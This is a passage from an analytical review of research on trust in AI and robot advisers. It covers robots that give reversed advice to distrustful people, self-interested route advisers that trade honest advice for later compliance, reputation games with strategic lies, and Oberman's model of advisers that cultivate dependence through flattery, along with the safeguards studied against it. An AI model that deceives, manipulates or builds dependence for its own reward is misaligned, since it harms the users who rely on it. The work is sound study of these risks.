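To discourage the robot from misleading the person, Guo, Shi and Yang give it a bonus when its recommendation turns out to be right. The bonus at site k is 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which falls from 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the fifteenth. In the example with trust at 0.3, straight advice is right 94% of the time and reversed advice 6% of the time. Straight advice therefore raises the expected bonus at the first site by 0.88 × 30.2, or about 27 points, which is more than the 15.4 points that misleading the person would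 save.

When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely changed the team's total, from −798 to −801. When trust started at 0.33 and people really did the opposite of the robot's advice, the bonus lowered the total from −768 to −833 but raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus made misleading advice rarer, but near the end of the mission, when the bonus had almost vanished, the robot still misled people who distrusted it.

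The size of the bonus in that study was a guess. In a follow-up, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, showed how to limit its effect on the task. They give each state of trust a score Φ and set the bonus at each step to

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

The discounted bonuses over N steps sum to γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. The first state is the same for every policy, so the bonus can affect the robot's choice of policy only through the final level of trust. If the scores of the possible final states differ by no more than ε / γᴺ, the robot loses at most ε in expected task reward.

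In one simulation, a robot with no bonus reversed its advice once trust fell below a threshold. Allowing a loss of up to 30 points narrowed the range of trust levels at which it did this, and allowing 300 made it give honest advice in most states. The guarantee limits how much reward the team loses but does not ensure honest advice. A designer who wants honesty could instead forbid the robot to recommend an action it believes to be worse, and accept the lost reward with people who do the opposite of what it recommends.

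### Three different objectives

These cases involve three easily confused aims: earning the most reward for the team, gaining the most trust, and matching trust to reliability. The table's first two rows are based on the simulations, and the third follows from the definition of calibration.

| Objective | Safe site, accurate robot, and a distrustful person who does the opposite | Robot that usually drops glasses, and a trusting person |
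|---|---|---|
| Most team reward | Recommend unnecessary gear | Fail with bottles on purpose, so that the person takes over the glass |
| Most trust | Recommend going without gear | Try the glass early, while the person is likely to step in |
| Trust that matches reliability | Recommend going without gear | Show that it handles bottles well and glasses badly |

The second and third aims agree in the first case only because trust starts out too low. If trust exceeded the robot's accuracy, a robot that maximised trust would still try to raise it, while one that calibrated trust would try to lower it. Guo, Yang and Shi describe a bonus for moving trust towards a chosen target, but they simulated only the version that raises trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a framework in which robots adjust their behaviour in response to measurements of trust,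 and the amount of trust required depends on the situation.

Experiments with people have mostly measured the first two aims. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues recorded rewards, interventions and trust ratings, as did Mangalindan and colleagues. In the table-clearing task, the robot never failed, so every intervention was a mistake and fewer interventions meant better reliance. But interventions would also have fallen if the robot had won unearned trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) set out to test whether planning lowers a team's total cost and raises trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot gained more trust by learning a person's priorities during the task if it had started with a poor estimate of them. Neither lower cost nor higher trust shows whether people trusted the robot as much as it deserved.

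Srinivasan and Thomason come closest to the third aim because they measured appropriate reliance, counting responses to right and wrong advice separately. They did not check whether trust ratings moved closer to the AI's accuracy. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) explicitly aims for calibration and reports higher rewards on data from earlier studies, but leaves tests on live users to later work.

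*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) uses a driving simulator to test three ways for an automated car to influence a human driver as the car merges. Participants rate their comfort and trust, and whether they could anticipate the car's next move. These ratings can show whether people accept being influenced, but a car could score well on all of them and still be less safe than its passengers or other drivers believe.

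Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an aid is modelling their trust. Their counter-explanations could still work after this disclosure, since they openly give the user a reason for doubt, but the reversed recommendations could not work. A person who knew that the robot was recommending the opposite of what its own assessment supported would no longer respond as the robot's plan predicted.

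## Route advice from an adviser with its own interests

The robot that recommended needless protective gear had the same goal as the person it misled, but many advisers do not. A company may design a navigation system to save fuel while the driver wants to arrive quickly, so the route it recommends can be slower. Levy and Sarne's car-buying advisers gave second-best advice to raise the user's profit. But an adviser with its own interests may give up some benefit now so that the driver will later accept advice that serves the adviser.

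In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2012) treated route advice from a system with its own interests as a planning problem. They argue that if the system often suggests routes that are much better for it than for the driver, the driver may ignore its later suggestions. Azaria, Gal and colleagues added a second task in a journal version with the same title.

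### A choice selection process

Azaria and colleagues call this kind of repeated interaction a choice selection process. Each round has four steps:

1. The adviser sees the state of the world, such as the travel time and fuel use of every road that day.
2. It suggests one action from a fixed set.
3. The person, who cannot see the state, chooses an action, which may differ from the suggestion.
4. Both sides incur a cost that depends on the state and the person's choice.

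Another round follows with probability γ, which serves as the discount factor. Only the adviser knows how road conditions vary and how bad each outcome is for both sides. The driver learns only how long the chosen road took.

### Modelling the driver's habits

The researchers assumed that drivers judge each option by how it has turned out before. With four roads, a driver has five options: the four roads and "do what the adviser suggests". The driver keeps a running cost z for each option, and the four models differ in how they calculate z.

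| Model | Running cost of an option | Misfit on new choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Sum of past costs, each divided by δ × the number of rounds since | 169.4 |
| Exponential smoothing | After each use, m × latest cost + (1 − m) × old running cost | 172.2 |
| SoftMax | Plain average of the costs when the driver used the option | 178.5 |
| Short-term memory | Average over the last seven rounds | 186.9 |

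When a driver does not use an option in a round, the hyperbolic and short-term memory models assign it a default travel time equal to the average time on the slowest road. Ignoring the advice therefore counts against it much as a slow trip would.

All four models then use the same rule for the choice itself. The probability that the driver takes road a is

[e^(−λz(a)) + B] / [sum of e^(−λz) over all five options],

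where B is e^(−λz(advice)) if a is the recommended road and 0 otherwise. The parameter λ sets how strongly the driver favours options with low running costs. If all five running costs are equal, the driver takes the recommended road with probability 2/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

To fit the models, Azaria and colleagues collected 2,250 choices from 90 people who had either a simple adviser or none. They chose the parameters that made these choices most probable, then tested each model on choices left out of the fitting. The hyperbolic model did best, but the differences were modest. Judging by their size, the misfit scores seem to be averages over test sets of 225 choices. If so, the hyperbolic model gave the road a driver took a typical probability of 47%, compared with 44% for the worst model and 25% for random guessing.

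In the hyperbolic model as written, δ divides every cost by the same number, which has the same effect as changing λ. It therefore doesn't affect how quickly memory fades. The last trip always counts in full, the one before it counts half, and the one before that counts a third.

### From a model of the driver to advice

With such a model, the adviser's problem becomes an MDP whose state includes today's road conditions and the whole history of advice, choices and costs. This MDP is too large to solve exactly, so Azaria and colleagues tried two approximations.

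The first planner uses simulation to estimate, for each road it could recommend, the total expected fuel use today and in all later rounds, assuming that later advice will be random. This assumption probably makes it undervalue the driver's trust, since trust does little to save fuel when the advice is random. In the researchers' simulations, random advice reduced fuel use by only 3% compared with no advice.

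The second approximation is the social agent for advice provision, or SAP. Each day it recommends the road with the lowest value of

(1 − w) × driver's cost / average driver's cost + w × adviser's cost / average adviser's cost.

The weight w measures the agent's selfishness, from 0, where its advice is based only on the driver's time, to 1, where it is based only on fuel. To choose w, Azaria and colleagues simulated 10,000 drivers for each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the value that led to the lowest fuel use. The advice therefore takes the driver's time into account only because this makes the driver more willing to follow advice that saves fuel.

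All the planning happens before the first trip. Afterwards, SAP applies the same formula every day, whatever the driver has done. In an example from Azaria and colleagues, the agent recommended a road that used 4.19 litres of fuel and took 18 minutes, rather than one that used 3 litres but took 43 minutes. The next day it recommended a road that used 1.6 litres but took 31 minutes. The driver accepted both recommendations.

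The formula produces the first recommendation without reference to the second day, although the sequence looks like a favour followed by a request. The average road in the experiment took 68 minutes and used 5.6 litres. With w at 0.58, the 18-minute road has a lower score than the 43-minute road (0.55 against 0.58), so SAP recommends the faster road. It would have recommended the road that used less fuel if w had been above about 0.63.

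### Results on the road

Azaria and colleagues recruited people online to choose among four roads to work. Participants earned more for shorter trips. They knew that the adviser's goal differed from theirs and that another round would follow with probability 0.96. All of them played 25 rounds. The conference paper reports 375 participants in the route study. The journal version, which leaves out some of the tests, reports 123. Neither gives the size of each group.

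One version of SAP used the hyperbolic model to set w. Another assumed ε-greedy drivers, who usually take the option with the best average so far and occasionally try one at random.

| Adviser | w | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Always the fastest road | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Always the road with least fuel | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
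| SAP, ε-greedy model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Planner using simulation | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| SAP, hyperbolic model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

SAP with the hyperbolic model used significantly less fuel than every other adviser. It used 14% less than the adviser that always recommended the road with least fuel, and drivers followed its advice much more often. Always recommending that road is the one-step policy, because in the researchers' model the chance that a driver follows the advice depends on past trips and not on which road the adviser names today. The comparison is therefore good evidence that accounting for later adherence helps the adviser. A weight chosen in advance was enough to do this, and it did better than the planner that looked ahead every day.

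When SAP used the hyperbolic model, drivers' trips took slightly longer than with no advice and about eight minutes longer than with an adviser that always recommended the fastest road. The less selfish version of SAP was better for both sides than no advice, cutting fuel use by 7% and trip times by over seven minutes. But the more selfish version scored better on the designers' objective because it saved a further 0.68 litres of fuel.

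People also followed the less selfish SAP more often than the adviser that always recommended the fastest road. Azaria and colleagues suggest that consistently excellent advice may have seemed too good to be true. They did not test this, and chance differences between the groups could also explain the result.

The more selfish version's fuel advantage shrank when the researchers tried new people and new road conditions. Fuel use was 12% lower than with the less selfish version in the first experiment, 5% lower on new roads where time and fuel varied independently, and 3% lower where a traffic engineering model linked them. Drivers' trips took 5.5 minutes longer in the first of these new road conditions and 2.6 minutes longer in the second.

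### A climate control task

The journal version adds a task small enough to solve as an MDP. In each of 25 rounds, a driver saw how hot the day was and set a car's climate control to a power level from 1 to 10. The driver's score was twice the comfort level minus the power level, while the adviser aimed only to keep power low. Drivers could partly follow the advice. For example, a driver who would have chosen level 6 could respond to a suggestion of 2 by choosing 4.

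This called for different models of the driver. The simplest used the true score, and a second let the data determine how much people cared about comfort and power. The next models added trust, calculated as

trust = 1 / (1 + e^−(N − F)),

where F is the running cost of following the advice and N is the running cost of not following it. If ignoring the advice has cost the driver two units more than following it, trust is 0.88. A driver with more trust is more strongly drawn to settings near the recommended one. The best model also let people's estimates of their comfort improve with practice. Its misfit was 677, compared with 831 for the model that used the true score and 864 for the hyperbolic model from the route task, which ignores the day's heat.

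| Adviser | Participants | Power used | Driver's score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 5.20 | 12.29 | – |
| Always best for the driver | 58 | 5.20 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Always the lowest power | 47 | 4.44 | 11.26 | 19.5% |
| Solved MDP | 55 | 4.36 | 11.65 | 33.8% |
| SAP | 55 | 3.95 | 11.02 | 34.5% |

SAP again did best for the adviser (p < 0.001 against each of the others), and its users scored lowest. The MDP policy was optimal only for a simplified driver, because Azaria and colleagues had to drop learning from the model and divide running costs into 40 ranges to make the problem solvable. They suggest that the MDP relied too heavily on this inexact model, while SAP used its model only to choose a weight. But SAP's model was also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that a simple rule would beat full planning with the same model.

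### When the listener asks about motives

In these models the driver never considers why the adviser recommends a road, whereas game theory usually assumes that listeners do. In an equilibrium, each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, so the listener interprets each message by considering what an adviser with each possible motive would say.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who does not know the adviser's motives and can judge reliability only by what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation. An adviser whose interests oppose the listener's may therefore tell the truth while little is at stake and lie when it would gain more from lying.

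An invented two-day example shows the reasoning. Each day, a driver chooses between two roads, each equally likely to be the fast one. The slow road takes 10 minutes longer on the first day and 50 minutes longer on the second, when the driver has a flight to catch. The driver believes there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend who always tells the truth, and a 40% chance that the adviser is an enemy who gains a point for each minute the driver loses. After each trip, the driver finds out whether the advice was true.

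If an enemy adviser lies on the first day, the driver knows to ignore its advice on the second day and guess a route, which takes 25 minutes on average.

| Enemy's plan | Gain on day 1 | Gain on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Telling the truth first is better for the adviser if 50γ > 10 + 25γ, that is, if γ > 0.4. An enemy that plans only one step ahead lies on the first day. One that plans further ahead gives good advice until the stakes rise, so its early advice is more honest here, but its eventual lie does more harm.

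The driver can understand all this and still follow the advice on the second day, because following it loses 0.4 × 50 = 20 minutes on average and guessing loses 25. But the driver has learned nothing from the first day's good advice. A friend and an enemy would both have given it, so the chance that the adviser is a friend is still 60%.

True advice on the first day raises the driver's trust only if an enemy would sometimes have lied. Suppose the adviser has a 40% chance of being a friend. If enemies always told the truth on the first day, that chance would still be 40% on the second, and the driver would not follow the advice. In equilibrium, an enemy therefore tells the truth on the first day only two-thirds of the time. After true advice, the chance that the adviser is a friend rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50%, and the driver takes the recommended road 70% of the time on the second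 day. An enemy then expects 35 points whether it lies or tells the truth on the first day, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

A concern for reputation can make even a friendly adviser less honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who has the same preferences as the listener but fears seeming biased. If this adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. Azaria (2012) describes a traffic system that shares drivers' goal of arriving quickly but may also try to collect more tolls. By Morris's argument, a system with no interest in tolls might still avoid recommending a toll road, even when it is the fastest route, because the advice would look self-serving. According to the survey *Signaling Games* (2007), concern for reputation can make messages more or less informative, depending on the application.

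### Habits or motives

The two approaches make different predictions about the same driver. In the hyperbolic model, a good trip makes the driver more likely to follow the next suggestion, whatever the adviser's motive. A bad trip makes the driver less likely to follow it, but this effect fades with time. In the two-day example, a good trip may change nothing, while a single lie proves to the driver that the adviser is hostile, and that effect does not fade.

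The climate control results fit the habit-based approach better. Azaria and colleagues point out that a fully rational adviser in that task would always recommend level 1, since its only aim is to keep power use low. A fully rational driver would learn nothing from this advice and would choose as if there were none. Yet people with such an adviser used 15% less power than people without one. People also followed SAP's exact advice almost as often as that of an adviser that shared their interests, although SAP's users had lower scores than people with no adviser.

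But neither experiment tested the main situation in Sobel's theory, where an adviser builds up credibility and then uses it to tell one very valuable lie. The stakes did not rise over time, and SAP applied the same weight in every round. Participants also knew only that the adviser's goal differed from theirs, so they had little basis for judging what it would gain from each suggestion. In a clearer test, researchers would tell only some participants exactly what the adviser gains, give everyone the same run of good advice, and then offer a recommendation with much more at stake. If people respond only to past results, both groups should follow that recommendation equally often.

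A designer's choice of approach matters because each fails in a different way. An adviser tuned to users' habits may lose its influence once they work out its motives. Azaria and colleagues warn that users might feel manipulated if SAP changed its weight based on how often they accepted advice. An adviser designed for fully rational users may miss gains that are possible with real people, as happened with the adviser that always recommended the lowest power.

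### Checking the adviser against a personal AI

The drivers in the route study had no other source of information. Azaria and colleagues proposed studying drivers who could also use their own navigation device or listen to traffic reports. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a general version of this situation, in which a person may check an institution's advice with an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The institution does not know whether the person will check, but it can predict the assistant's answer by asking it the same question.

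The person has to estimate a number and averages the available figures, with more weight on sources that seem more precise. Their own first estimate has weight 1, the institution's advice has weight e and the personal AI's answer has weight k. The institution wants the final estimate to be as close as possible to a target T, which may be the truth or merely what suits the institution. If the person consults the AI with probability q, the institution's best advice is

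T + (T − first estimate) / e + Δ × (T − AI's answer),

where Δ = q k (1 + e)² / { e [ (1 − q)(1 + e + k)² + q(1 + e)² ] }.

The second term corrects the person's own error, and the third counteracts the personal AI's influence. Suppose a shop manager is deciding how many units to order. The institution's target and the manager's first estimate are both 100, but the personal AI's answer is 80. Let e be 1 and k be 2.

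| Chance of consulting the AI | Institution's advice | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 108 | 40 |
| 2/3 | 113 | 44 |
| 1 | 140 | 0 |

If the manager always consults the AI, advice of 140 exactly offsets the AI's answer, and the order is 100. If the manager consults it half the time, the institution has to give the same advice in both cases. Advice of 108 leads to an order of 104 without the AI and 92 with it. The institution is therefore worst off when people consult the AI some of the time, and how badly it does depends on trust only through the ratio k / (1 + e). Exaggeration eventually becomes pointless when trust in the AI is very high, because the institution's advice hardly affects the order when people consult the AI but still distorts it when they don't.

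Law, ethics or reputation may prevent an institution from exaggerating, so Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an institution that always recommends its target but can pay to become more credible, for example by obtaining a certificate or adding explanations. The table applies their formula to an institution that can raise its weight e from 1 to 3. It shows the maximum value of this improvement, measured as the reduction in average squared miss.

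| Manager's first estimate and AI's answer | Never consults the AI | Consults it half the time | Always consults it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 100, AI 80 | 0 | 28 | 56 |
| Manager 80, AI 100 | 75 | 44 | 14 |

In the first case, credibility has no value to the institution until the AI starts to lead the manager away from the target. In the second, the AI already corrects most of the manager's mistake, so the institution has less reason to invest in credibility as use of the AI spreads. An institution whose target is the truth may therefore invest less in credibility when personal AI is accurate and more when it is misleading. But if the target serves only the institution, an accurate AI can increase the institution's incentive to become more persuasive.

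Liu and Sinchaisri model a single decision and do not test the model on people. In their model, the institution buys credibility, whereas Sobel's adviser earns it by being accurate. The person takes the institution's advice at face value, even when the institution exaggerates to offset the AI. A manager who repeatedly saw advice of 140 when 100 was right would probably give that advice less weight.

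In the two-day example, checking reduces what an enemy gains by earning the driver's trust first. Suppose the driver may check the advice before the flight, but not on the first day, and that a check always reveals the fast road. If the chance of a check is c, an enemy who tells the truth on the first day expects 50(1 − c) points, and one who lies that day expects 10 + 25(1 − c). When c exceeds 60%, lying on the first day is better for the enemy, so the driver discovers the enemy when a wrong turn adds only 10 minutes.

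## When an adviser gains by making itself needed

Azaria and colleagues' route adviser benefited from drivers' trust only because trusting drivers took more of the roads that saved fuel. An adviser rewarded for users' approval may benefit from reliance more directly, if people who already defer to it also rate its answers more highly. The reward for approval alone then creates an incentive to build dependence. Oberman works out when this incentive is strong enough to change the advice.

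The model addresses an old idea in AI safety called boxing, which means giving a possibly dangerous system no means of acting in the world and letting it only answer questions. Boxing's apparent safety depends on people being free to ignore the answers, and Oberman objects that they may use that freedom less and less. For example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone.

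### Reliance as an investment

Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest follows habit, as in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, but here reliance changes after each round to

ε′ = (1 − d)ε + η(1 − ε),

where d is the share of reliance that fades each round and η is the strength with which the message builds it. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for growth.

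In each round, the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance (η = 0), or cultivate reliance with a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance lowers that round's approval by c. In both cases, the person's existing reliance adds αε to the approval, on the assumption that people who defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

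A one-step policy never cultivates, because cultivation brings an immediate loss and a benefit only in later rounds. All cultivation in this model therefore comes from planning.

Suppose first that reliance does not fade, so d = 0. One cultivating message raises reliance by η(1 − ε), which adds αη(1 − ε) to the approval in every later round. The discount weights of those rounds, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ). Cultivating therefore pays if

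αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

For a person who starts with no reliance, ε is 0, and solving for γ gives the patience threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c).

Oberman's main example uses α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01. An adviser that sends a cultivating message then gives up 0.1 now and gains 0.01 in each later round. It breaks even when the weights on the later rounds add up to ten, which happens at γ* = 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909.

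As reliance grows, each further message adds less. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the level at which cultivation stops:

ε(stop) = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

Oberman proves that, without fading, the best plan is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches this level and then give helpful answers forever. Cultivating early is better because the added reliance brings approval for longer. The table applies the formulas to a person who starts with no reliance.

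| Discount factor γ | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance when cultivation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

These levels can overstate what would happen to a typical user. If 1 − γ is the chance that the relationship ends after each round, relationships with γ = 0.95 last 20 rounds on average, and only about 4% last 64 rounds. After 20 rounds of cultivation, reliance is 18%. The adviser's gain is also modest. If a fully helpful answer earns 1 point of approval, cultivation raises the discounted total from 20 to about 21.2, or about 6%. This calculation is not Oberman's. An imperfect learning process might miss an advantage that small.

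Fading reliance weakens the incentive further. The threshold becomes c / (αη + c(1 − d)), which rises to 0.952 if reliance fades by 5% per round. An adviser with γ = 0.95 would then never cultivate. If reliance fades by 10% per round, cultivating is not worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. Where it is still worthwhile, the adviser may have to continue indefinitely to replace the lost reliance. In one case Oberman computed, with η = 0.1, d = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser never stops and reliance settles at two-thirds.

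### Sessions of 15 and 16 rounds

Oberman next considers sessions of limited length, with reliance returning to zero between them. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round can raise approval only in the other 14. With γ = 0.95 and no fading within the session, the gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. One more round brings the gain to 0.102. The best policy therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions and does in 16-round ones.

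The change is abrupt, but its effect is tiny at first, because in a 16-round session only the first message is worth using to cultivate reliance. The effect grows in calculations for longer sessions.

| Rounds per session | Rounds of cultivation | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |

An evaluator who studied the optimal adviser in 15-round sessions would find only helpful answers, but the same reward would lead to heavy cultivation in a product that people use for months. Oberman therefore argues that safety evaluations should consider the length of the relationship and the system's memory as well as its behaviour in tests.

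### A check made once

Suppose a company establishes before release that people follow the advice in at most 5% of cases. No message can then change the probability of any outcome in the next round by more than five percentage points. This bound follows from the definition of ε, so it holds for every possible message. If cultivation later raises reliance to 47%, a message can shift the probabilities by up to 47 points. Every message along the way still stays within its limit, because the limit is the person's reliance at the time.

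A certificate of this kind measures reliance before the conversation changes it, and Oberman proves that no such certificate can limit the eventual loss. For any starting level of reliance below 100% and any proposed limit short of total loss, there is a discount factor close enough to 1 at which the optimal adviser causes a loss above that limit.

Screening for messages that change what people do would not solve the problem either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already intended. For example, praising a user's own plan doesn't change what they do in that round, but it may make them more likely to follow the next suggestion.

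The proof applies to a one-time check. A company could also measure reliance every month and respond when it rises, but Oberman does not analyze such adaptive safeguards. The result is therefore an argument for measuring reliance repeatedly.

### A cap on reliance

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. The cap protects the person's power, which Oberman defines as the value they can guarantee through their own choices, even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. If the adviser can recommend any action the person could take, relying on it more never increases this guaranteed value.

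In the simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. With a cap of ε, the person can guarantee an average of 1 − ε per round, so a 20% cap leaves them with at least 0.8.

The protection is weaker when decisions have lasting effects, since one bad step can lower the value of every later round. Oberman's general bound on the lost guarantee, in discounted total value, is

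cap / (1 − γ)².

A person could lose at most 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, the cap must be below 5%. Even a cap of 2% allows a loss of up to 8 out of a possible 20.

A cap on reliance also cannot undo harm. Someone who sells their home on an adviser's suggestion does not get it back by ignoring most of its other suggestions. Oberman gives an example with two states, a good one, and a bad one that the person can never leave. If reliance stays at a cap of 5% and the adviser always directs the person towards the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state falls to about 8% after 50 rounds.

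The same limit applies to good advice. Suppose a person decides correctly 60% of the time alone and would be right 90% of the time by always following the adviser. If they follow a random 20% of its suggestions, their accuracy is 66%, so the limit leads to 24 more mistakes per 100 decisions than full reliance would. A person who could tell when the adviser was right would lose less by relying on it only in those cases, but the model doesn't include such users.

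A cap also leaves the adviser with a reason to encourage reliance up to the permitted level. It would be hard to enforce, because ε describes how a person acts and a company controls only the product. The company could, for instance, withhold advice on a fixed share of decisions, but people might then follow the remaining advice more closely.

### Frequent resets

A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If that level is zero and sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round example, each session ends before the adviser can gain overall from cultivating reliance. But removing this incentive does not limit how much reliance can grow within a session. If messages built reliance at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, 14 of them would raise it from zero to 77%, and an adviser might send such messages for reasons other than later approval.

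The safe session length also depends heavily on the rate η. If η is 0.1 and the other numbers are unchanged, the adviser gains by cultivating in any session longer than two rounds. A designer who chose 15-round sessions based on the slower rate would leave the incentive in place.

Resets erase useful memory, so an assistant that helps someone manage a long illness would have to relearn the person's history in every session. If that took three rounds, it would take up a fifth of a 15-round session. Oberman acknowledges that both safeguards make a system less useful, but does not estimate by how much.

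Deleting the assistant's memory or starting a new chat may also leave the user's reliance intact. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model kept no information between sessions, but participants' reported willingness to take its advice still rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. The increase was not significantly different in a group whose model remembered earlier conversations. These changes were small and self-reported, and the study had no comparison group without an AI.

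Resetting an adviser between sessions can mean rewarding it for each session separately or wiping its memory, and the two have different effects when people remember earlier sessions. If designers reward the adviser for each 15-round session separately, it gains nothing from its effects on later sessions, even if the person's reliance carries over. If they reward it for approval across all sessions, it can still gain from those effects after its memory is wiped, as long as the person's reliance carries over. How designers set the reward may therefore matter more than what they delete.

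### Whether reliance raises approval

Oberman reports no behavioural data, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative. The most important untested assumption is that reliance raises approval. If α is 0, cultivating brings no benefit, so a planning adviser never does it. Halving α raises the threshold from 0.909 to 0.952, just enough to remove the incentive at γ = 0.95.

The assumption is plausible for someone who has stopped checking the answers. But a person who follows more advice also experiences more of its consequences, so they may rate a bad adviser lower. In the example of the two tasks, the person increasingly gives up what they value, while their approval keeps rising.

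Experiments with chatbots give mixed support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions to seek a personal relationship with the user. People rated these versions less engaging over time, by 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale, and their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the weeks. Ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same.

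Attachment and approval can therefore move in opposite directions. This suggests that the incentive depends on what designers measure. A system rewarded for ratings might gain little from attachment, while one rewarded for continued use might gain more. The finding does not refute Oberman's assumption, because being sad to end a conversation differs from following advice, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

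People can also rate an adviser highly without being much influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. People found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that in real use, conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received above-average approval, although this does not show that reliance caused the approval.

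### Reliance that grows without cultivation

In Oberman's model, reliance grows only when the adviser cultivates it, and the quality of the advice has no effect. But the driver in the opening story stopped checking because the directions were usually right, and in Leffrang and colleagues' flood experiment, people gave an algorithm's forecasts more weight after a run of accurate ones. Oberman leaves out quality to get guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is.

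The omission makes cultivation look more profitable than it may be. Suppose helpful answers build reliance at half the rate of cultivating messages, 0.005 instead of 0.01. With γ = 0.95, the extra reliance from one cultivating message is then worth at most

0.005 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.995) = 0.087,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. The adviser would never cultivate, yet without fading, the person's reliance would still approach 100%.

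Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a similar process. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do alone, and delegation weakens their own skill, which makes the AI look even better. Depending on where people start, they end up either working independently or delegating everything. Nobody in this model gains by cultivating reliance, so removing an adviser's incentive would not prevent full delegation. Oberman also acknowledges that a reset would not restore lost skill.

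The starting level of reliance also matters. Oberman's examples begin at zero, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of people who discussed a personal matter with the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice. If reliance started at 75%, it could grow only a quarter as much, and the adviser would gain from cultivating it only with γ above about 0.976. But the person's guarantee would already be low even without cultivation. Following advice on one matter is also much less than letting the adviser direct three-quarters of one's behaviour, so the figure gives only a rough idea of where real users begin.

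### People who reason about the advice

The person in Oberman's model either follows the advice or acts as though they had never seen it. Real people can also use the advice as information. A driver told to leave the motorway may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who can do this can guarantee themselves at least as good an outcome as the person in the model can, so Oberman's bounds may overstate the loss.

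Reasoning about an adviser's motives, as the driver does in Sobel's theory, offers further protection, but it does not recover all the information lost to biased advice. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user believes they are. Its advice leans towards what the user would like to be true. Sophisticated users correct for the predictable part of this bias but still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the bias mistake the AI's agreement for evidence that they are right.

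### Relying on a good adviser

The equations also apply to an adviser that works for the user. Take the person who is right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the adviser. Each unit of reliance is then worth 0.3 correct decisions per round. Suppose the adviser can build reliance by taking time to show its record of past successes, at a cost equivalent to 0.1 correct decisions. With η = 0.01, this pays for the user if γ exceeds

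0.1 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 0.971.

An adviser that expects a long relationship would build reliance for the user's benefit, much as Steyvers and Mayer's adviser stays silent now so that people will listen later. But the formula includes only how quickly reliance can be built and how much must be given up to build it. If flattery built reliance faster than an honest record did, an adviser that maximised the user's correct decisions would flatter.

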